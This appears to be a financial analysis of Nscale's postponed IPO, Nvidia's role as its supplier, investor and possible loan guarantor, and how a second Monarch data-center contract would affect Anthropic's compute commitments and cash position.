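News broke in early December that Nscale had postponed its IPO to 2027. *英国AI云服务商Nscale将IPO推迟至2027年 拟至少筹集300亿美元支持数据中心建设* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 东方财富网, attributed the delay to shaky investor confidence in AI infrastructure and to construction problems in Britain and Norway. The site's second article, *Nscale被曝推迟IPO至明年 446亿美元Anthropic合同交付面临融资考验* (2026), cited unnamed people who said that March was the most likely month for the IPO but that the date could still change. The article also warned that Anthropic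 might end the August contract if financing or construction fell behind schedule.

A delay of a few months to the IPO need not stop Nscale from financing the buildings. Nscale reportedly aimed to raise about $3 billion in the IPO, which would cover only a tenth of the cost of the first building. By March it may have an air permit for the power plant, audited accounts for 2026 and more working sites, and investors might then pay more for the shares.

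The first capacity at Monarch is due in late 2027, so a March IPO would still leave only about nine months to finish the first part of the building. Nscale would have to order most of the equipment before the IPO, so it needs either lenders who will commit by then or a financially stronger company, most obviously Nvidia, to guarantee the loans.

### Nvidia's part in the financing

Nvidia is Nscale's chip supplier, shareholder and lender, and has discussed guaranteeing some of Nscale's debt. It also agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, so it has money at stake in both companies.

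Critics call such arrangements circular financing. Nvidia gives Nscale money, Nscale spends it on Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia reports a sale that it partly funded. If many sales worked this way, Nvidia's revenue would overstate outside demand for its products. Telecom equipment makers lent heavily to their own customers in the late 1990s, and some lost billions of dollars when those customers failed.

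The arrangement is especially tempting for a company with high profit margins. Suppose Nvidia spends 30 cents to make chips that it sells for a dollar. If it invests a dollar in Nscale and Nscale spends that dollar on chips, Nvidia ends up with a dollar's worth of notes or shares at a cost of 30 cents. It can lose money on many such investments and still profit overall. But this assumes that Nvidia could not have sold the same chips to someone else, which it usually could have when chips are scarce.

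Nvidia is both Nscale's main chip supplier and the largest investor in its pre-IPO round, which Forkast called a "structural tension". But the chips for the first Monarch building would cost between $16 billion and $23 billion, so Nvidia's $2 billion investment would cover about a tenth of them even if Nscale spent all of it there. Lenders and other investors would have to provide the rest.

The defenders mainly reply that outside demand ultimately pays for the chips. Nscale would repay its lenders from Anthropic's rent, and Anthropic earns most of its income from people and companies that use Claude. Those customers paid Anthropic $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026, more than the maximum Nvidia has agreed to invest in it. Six months' rent on the first building would be about $3.7 billion. On these numbers, the demand is real and Nvidia is not simply paying for its own sales.

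A debt guarantee would weaken this reply. If Nvidia promised to repay most of the $30 billion should Nscale fail to, outside lenders would rely mostly on Nvidia's finances and care less about whether Monarch was a good project. Their loans would then be much weaker evidence of how they judged Nscale and Anthropic.

The guarantee could easily be worth more to Nscale than the $2 billion. If it lowered the interest rate on $30 billion from 9% to 6%, Nscale would save nearly $600 million a year, or about $3.5 billion over six years. Lenders might also accept a smaller margin of safety, which would reduce the amount Nscale has to raise from shareholders. Nvidia would presumably want something in return, such as a fee or more shares.

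Nvidia could have sensible reasons to agree. With a 70% profit margin, it would make about $16 billion on $23 billion of chips, which would cover the loss if it had to repay half of the loans. A guarantee might also lead Anthropic to use more Nvidia chips, since Amazon and Google, two of Anthropic's largest suppliers, design their own.

The main danger in the arrangement is that Nvidia's investments could all go wrong together. If demand for Claude fell sharply, Anthropic would struggle to pay its rent and Nscale its lenders. Nvidia would lose chip sales and the value of its stakes in both companies just as lenders called on the guarantee. Current demand is good evidence against the claim that the sales are fake, but the August contract would run until about the end of 2033, and nobody can be confident about demand that far ahead.

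Jensen Huang's resignation, which Dina reported, also makes it less certain that Nvidia will keep investing at this pace. A new chief executive could easily reconsider a guarantee that Nvidia had not yet signed. The $2 billion is safer because Nvidia has already committed it.

### Loughton and the doubts about Nscale

Microsoft abandoned Nscale's data center at Loughton, near London, because its power connection was late, even though Nscale had plenty of demand for computing.

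The same problem should not occur at Monarch, which would generate its own power. But the power plant still needs an air permit, and a lender would worry about a long delay there for the same reason. After Loughton, Nscale will also find it harder to cite a large customer as proof that a project will go ahead. Microsoft dropped out of both Loughton and Monarch in the same year, although it remains one of Nscale's two largest customers.

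Several writers have questioned whether investors should value Nscale on contracts for buildings it has not built. The Information's *How Nscale's Unbuilt Data Centers Undercut Its $35 Billion IPO Pitch* calls the company a "puny" newcomer whose growth and contracts look promising at first. The Next Web made a similar point in August, when Nscale had $51 billion of contracts but had earned only about $100 million in a recent quarter. Nscale counts a contract in full on the day it is signed.

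Cape Fear Advisors valued the delivery of Nscale's existing contracts at $16 billion. By its analysis, any higher valuation assumes that Nscale will find tenants for the Monarch campus and then obtain financing. A second Anthropic contract would support the assumption about tenants, but not necessarily the one about financing.

Nscale responds that its take-or-pay contracts secure its future income. That is a good answer to the concern that customers will lose interest, but critics worry mostly about construction, which take-or-pay does not help with.

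Nscale's record this year is the better evidence in its favour. It increased its active contracts from $0.5 billion to $6.4 billion, opened sites in two countries and won investment-grade ratings for two loans. This suggests that it can finish ordinary projects. It is weaker evidence that Nscale can finish Monarch, where it must also build a power plant and raise several times as much money as it has ever borrowed.

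### Paying for two buildings at once

If the second building also cost $30 billion, Nscale would need to raise at least $60 billion for the two, nearly twice its highest reported valuation.

The rent on the second building would be about $7.5 billion a year if the contract ran for six years. With the same interest rate, running costs and cushion for lenders, Nscale could borrow almost $24 billion against that rent. This would cover nearly all of the second building if it cost $24 billion, the average in the planning documents. If it cost $30 billion, Nscale would again be more than $6 billion short, bringing the total shortfall for both buildings to close to $13 billion.

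Nscale could probably fund the shareholders' part of the first building. It had $3.6 billion in cash at the end of September, expected another $1 billion from Nvidia in November, and might raise about $3 billion in an IPO. The total of about $7.6 billion would cover the $6.4 billion gap if Nscale spent no more than about $1.2 billion of it elsewhere. Almost nothing would be left for the second building.

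Anthropic and Nscale could still sign for the second building before the money is available, as they did for the first. A second contract might help Nscale sell shares. But it would not make the first building easier to build, and banks may be reluctant to lend for another 460 MW until some of the first 460 MW is working.

Nscale would most realistically arrange loans for the first building with Nvidia's help, sell shares in 2027, and then seek money for the second building. On this schedule, it would probably not finance the second building before the middle of 2027. It would then have about a year to install the engines and chips if it still hoped to open in the second half of 2028. Nscale could move faster if Nvidia guaranteed both buildings or if Anthropic paid part of the rent in advance. Paying in advance would expose Anthropic to some of the construction risk that the August contract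 mostly leaves with Nscale.

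## What the deal would add to Anthropic's obligations

When Anthropic amended its S-1 on 10 November 2026, it had signed contracts for $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing. That total almost certainly includes the August contract. A contract for the second Monarch building would add about $45 billion, or 5%, but it was still under negotiation, so Anthropic owed nothing under it.

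### When the payments fall due

Anthropic's compute commitments run to 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Anthropic expects to incur $70.7 billion in the 12 months after 30 September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. The table counts the $70.7 billion as part of the $451.6 billion, which is an assumption.

| Period | Commitments | Average per year |
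|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $70.7 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3 billion | $30 billion |

The second building would add nothing to the $70.7 billion, because even the first isn't due until late 2027. If the second opened in full in October 2028 at $7.5 billion a year, Anthropic would pay about $17 billion for it by the end of 2030. That would raise its commitments through 2030 by less than 4%. Anthropic would pay the other $28 billion after 2030, when its commitments to other suppliers are much smaller.

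### Why the published totals differ

*Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) noted that Anthropic had left its total commitments blank in the October filing. Journalists therefore had to calculate their own totals, and they used different parts of the filing. Reuters had published an earlier figure in September from a confidential draft, according to KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*.

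| Published total | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $475 billion | Cloud computing purchases in the October filing, without leases (Kahn) |
| $518 billion | Expected spending with six partners over ten years, from the September draft (KSL) |
| $542 billion to $567 billion | $417 billion of signed deals, plus an estimate for further capacity in 2028 to 2031 (Forlini) |
| About $750 billion to $800 billion | Purchases and leases together in the October filing (Kahn, Mowshowitz) |
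| $900.9 billion | Purchases and leases in the 10 November amendment (EconoTimes) |

Leases account for the largest increase. According to Global Data Center Hub, Anthropic had about $265.6 billion of purchase commitments at the end of June and $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. It added about $245 billion over the following months. The three figures total $832 billion but partly overlap, which is probably why Mowshowitz gave a total of roughly $800 billion.

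The total could be even higher than $900.9 billion. Forlini's upper figure includes up to $150 billion for TPUs, Google's own AI chips. Anthropic leaves that estimate out of its table of obligations, so the $900.9 billion probably excludes it too. Adding the full $150 billion would bring the total above $1 trillion.

None of these totals appears to include the proposed second deal. Of the $475 billion, Kahn attributed $389.9 billion to Amazon, Google, SpaceX and Microsoft. The August contract and a $34.9 billion contract with Lambda, another neocloud, bring that to $469.4 billion, and the remainder is too small to include another $45 billion. The total also rose by only $5.5 billion between the amendments of 2 and 10 November. 金融界's *Anthropic新增约100亿美元算力采购承诺 Lambda协议存取消风险* (2026), a Chinese report on the later amendment, put new commitments to Microsoft and Google at about $10 billion, but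 Anthropic had probably counted some of that in the earlier amendment.

### The main suppliers

*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists the minimum Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft. The figures for SpaceX and Nscale are maximums, so the table somewhat overstates their importance.

| Supplier | Sum | Main chips | If Anthropic wants to pay less |
|---|---|---|---|
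| Google | At least $121.3 billion to July 2033 | Google TPUs | It must make up any shortfall below the minimum |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion to 2029 | Nvidia GPUs | It can leave on 90 days' notice, starting in 2027 |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion to April 2036 | Amazon Trainium | It must make up any shortfall, and can cancel only for a serious breach |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion to June 2033 | Nvidia GPUs | It can cancel for a breach, or cancel blocks that Microsoft has not delivered |
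| Nscale (August contract) | Up to $44.6 billion over six years | Nvidia Vera Rubin | It can leave if Nscale misses milestones or supply standards |

Much of the remainder is leases for chips, buildings and power. Forlini reported that Anthropic will pay $125.2 billion in rent over five years under Anthropic Direct, the programme in which outside partners run data centers for the company.

Signing for the second Monarch building would raise Nscale's share of Anthropic's commitments from about 5% to just over 9%. Anthropic would then have promised Nscale up to twice the minimum it has promised Microsoft. Nscale had 25,000 GPUs running in November, so that is a lot to expect of it.

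Anthropic might have to pay for fuel on top of the rent. According to Global Data Center Hub, it will do so at some planned sites with their own gas-fired power. If Monarch is one of them, fuel would cost Anthropic roughly $160 million a year per building at the gas price assumed earlier, and more if the price rose.

### What Anthropic gains from a neocloud

Anthropic is short of computing power. It told investors that customer demand had consistently exceeded its capacity and that it had underestimated its needs. Growth in the use of Claude Code and Cowork, its tools for programming and office work, surprised the company this year, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*.

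Customers have noticed the shortage. The technology analyst Nick Patience cited a November survey by the research firm Futurum, in which 62% of companies using Claude said usage limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days, compared with 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Google's Gemini.

New capacity can therefore pay for itself quickly. One Monarch building would rent for about $625 million a month. In the third quarter, Anthropic took in $1.72 of revenue for every dollar it spent on computing. At that rate, the building would bring in about $1.1 billion a month. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, put the gain from opening data centers a month early at $1.3 billion, though that probably refers to more capacity than one building.

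Speed is nonetheless a weaker reason for the second building than for the first. Anthropic usually arranges computing 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, and the first Monarch capacity is due within that range, about 16 months after the August contract. If Anthropic signed for the second building at the end of 2026 and it opened in the second half of 2028, the wait would be 18 months to two years. Other suppliers might not be faster, though. Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the GPU capacity it rents from other companies was running late, Sean reported.

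Nvidia hardware is a better reason for the deal. Google and Amazon mostly want to sell Anthropic their own chips, which few other suppliers offer. Nvidia's chips are available from SpaceX, Microsoft and many neoclouds, so Anthropic can move work between suppliers if one fails to deliver or raises its prices.

Nscale also doesn't compete with Claude, unlike Google, Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX. But two Monarch buildings would have a combined 920 MW, at most about 6% of the more than 15 GW that Parekh expects Anthropic to have in 2028. That would improve Anthropic's bargaining position, but it would still depend on its rivals for computing capacity. Anthropic would also rely more on Nvidia, which has invested in both it and Nscale.

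### What a weaker supplier could cost

The main drawback is that Nscale may not deliver. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculated in *Adding It Up* that Nscale's commitments were 3,133 times a year's revenue, compared with 9.9 times for Oracle, a much older company that also builds data centers for AI. That ratio exaggerates the problem because Nscale's revenue has grown fast, but at its third-quarter pace, the August contract alone is still worth about 67 years of revenue.

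Anthropic has already had trouble with Lambda, the other neocloud. On 31 August, six days after the Nscale contract, a source told Reuters that Anthropic had signed with Lambda for a data center in Nueces County, Texas, according to CNA's *Anthropic signs US$35 billion cloud deal with Nvidia-backed Lambda, source says* (2026). By 10 November, Lambda had missed a deadline and Anthropic had the right to cancel. 金融界 reported that Lambda had failed to finish the data center in time, but Patience described a missed deadline for a lease. The lease account is much more likely, since a large data center takes longer than ten weeks to build.

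Anthropic told investors that it did not currently intend to cancel. It probably still wants the capacity, and it can press Lambda for better terms by threatening to leave. Nscale could end up in the same position if it misses a milestone at Monarch. The Lambda case suggests that Anthropic will tolerate some delay, which is mildly encouraging for Nscale, but the lenders would have to rely on Anthropic's patience.

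Nvidia has become more cautious. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said in mid-November that support for neoclouds would be "disciplined and selective", and that Nvidia's commitments would apply only once a neocloud had its own financing and capacity in operation, Patience reported. If that rule covers the guarantee Nvidia has discussed for Monarch, the guarantee would be far less useful, because Nscale wants it in order to get financing and would need the financing first.

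If Nscale failed before opening a building, Anthropic would owe little rent but would have to find 460 MW elsewhere. SpaceX charges about a third more per chip-hour for older chips. Replacing one building for a year at that price would cost Anthropic about $2.6 billion more than the planned rent, and the same number of chips would provide less computing. Anthropic might also have to turn customers away while it looked for replacement capacity.

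### Revenue, losses and the IPO

Anthropic's revenue and computing costs both rose sharply in the third quarter. The figures below come from Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) and, for computing, from Sean and Forlini.

| | April to June 2026 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Computing and infrastructure | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
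| Operating result | $1.0 billion profit | $0.6 billion loss |

Two full Monarch buildings would cost about $15 billion a year, or 22% of Anthropic's revenue at the third-quarter pace. The second building alone would cost about $1.9 billion a quarter, more than three times the latest operating loss. If Anthropic paid that rent today and earned nothing extra from the chips, it would clearly be losing money.

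The third-quarter loss included $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches donations. Without them, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Anthropic also spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing, which costs significantly more than capacity under its multi-year contracts. A building at Monarch could replace some of that short-term capacity, but not before late 2027.

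The rent should also be easier to afford by the time it starts. Anthropic expects revenue of about $190 billion to $200 billion in 2028, according to 财联社's *冲刺IPO之际 Anthropic据悉豪掷450亿美元锁定AI算力* (2026), a Chinese account of press reports from August. Two buildings would then cost about 8% of revenue. The forecast deserves some caution because it is nearly three times current revenue, especially since Anthropic was about to sell shares.

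Anthropic has since completed its IPO. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that it had sold about 1.1 billion new shares at $83 each, raising $91.6 billion before fees. It raised another $26.0 billion by selling non-voting shares to seven companies, including Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom. The IPO price was above the $70 to $78 range Anthropic had proposed and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026).

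Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. The share sales would add $117.6 billion, for a total of about $250 billion before fees and spending since then. The second deal's full price is 18% of that total.

Anthropic could cover Nscale's possible $13 billion shortfall on the two Monarch buildings by paying some of the rent in advance, with little effect on its own finances. It has supported a supplier before, by guaranteeing up to $500 million of payments under a data center company's power contract, but the possible shortfall is 26 times that amount.

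### The argument that Anthropic has promised too much

Kahn described a mismatch between Anthropic's fixed commitments to suppliers and its customers' freedom to spend less. Anthropic expects its growth to slow. If revenue falls behind the commitments, the company could be paying for data centers it does not need. On this view, a second Nscale contract would worsen an existing problem, even if it were a small share of Anthropic's total commitments.

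The commitments are only partly fixed. Anthropic disclosed that $213.8 billion of them, nearly a quarter, either depend on a supplier obtaining financing, facilities or approvals, or carry termination rights, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). The August contract is probably in this group. Anthropic expects only $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion to fall due by September 2027. That is too little to include the SpaceX agreements, which will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, so those probably belong to a separate group of agreements that Anthropic can leave.

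But most of these exits, like those in the August contract, protect Anthropic from a supplier's failure, not from a fall in demand. A slump in AI would help a little, because lenders would pull out of unfinished projects and Anthropic could cancel when suppliers missed their deadlines. It would still owe Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion if they delivered.

The exit right in the SpaceX agreements can also hurt Anthropic, because SpaceX has it too. SpaceX can give notice from January 2027 on one agreement and from March on the other. If it gave notice as early as possible in January, Anthropic would lose the capacity by early April, more than six months before the first Monarch chips are due.

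Anthropic's customers can leave. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use. At the end of June, customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future spending, around 15% of what Anthropic has to pay in the year to September 2027. Anthropic has been offering discounts to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with minimum payments, which should raise that share over time.

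So far customers have mostly stayed and spent more. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. Rijo reported that more than 1,900 customers had each brought in over $1 million in the past 12 months, and about 250 had brought in over $10 million. These figures are strong evidence of demand, but they cover a year in which AI tools improved very quickly and many companies first used them seriously. Futurum's survey also suggests a reason to switch, because users of ChatGPT and Gemini ran into limits much less often.

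Anthropic's revenue growth has already slowed, from 144% between the first and second quarters to 47% between the second and third. Mowshowitz blamed a period when Claude models were weaker compared with their rivals, and thought growth would probably pick up again in the fourth quarter. If he is right, the slowdown may be temporary, but one or two disappointing models can quickly reduce Anthropic's growth, and its contracts with suppliers last much longer than any model stays ahead of its rivals.

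Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that the company plans for this risk by basing its commitments on a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it thought possible, so that it could still pay if demand disappointed. But Anthropic's purchase commitments then grew from about $54.6 billion at the end of that month to nearly five times as much by June 2026. Demand also grew enormously, so Anthropic may have kept to the rule, but his earlier statement isn't evidence that it did.

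The table gives a rough idea of the danger if Anthropic's revenue never rises above its third-quarter pace, its costs other than computing stay the same, and every supplier delivers on time. It leaves out interest, tax and the non-cash donation charges.

| | Year to September 2027 | Each year from then to the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $67.8 billion | $67.8 billion |
| Signed commitments | $70.7 billion | $117.2 billion |
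| Other costs | $22.7 billion | $22.7 billion |
| Shortfall | $25.6 billion | $72.1 billion |

Starting with $250 billion, Anthropic would run out of money around November 2030. To avoid any shortfall after September 2027, it would need about twice its current revenue, which it would reach after two more quarters of growth like last quarter's. Anthropic is therefore counting on further growth to meet its commitments, but it has enough cash to cover shortfalls for several years if that growth doesn't happen.

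If the second Monarch building opened in October 2028 and brought in no extra revenue, Anthropic would run out of money only about two months sooner. If revenue fell by a third and did not recover, the money would run out about a year sooner, even without the second building.
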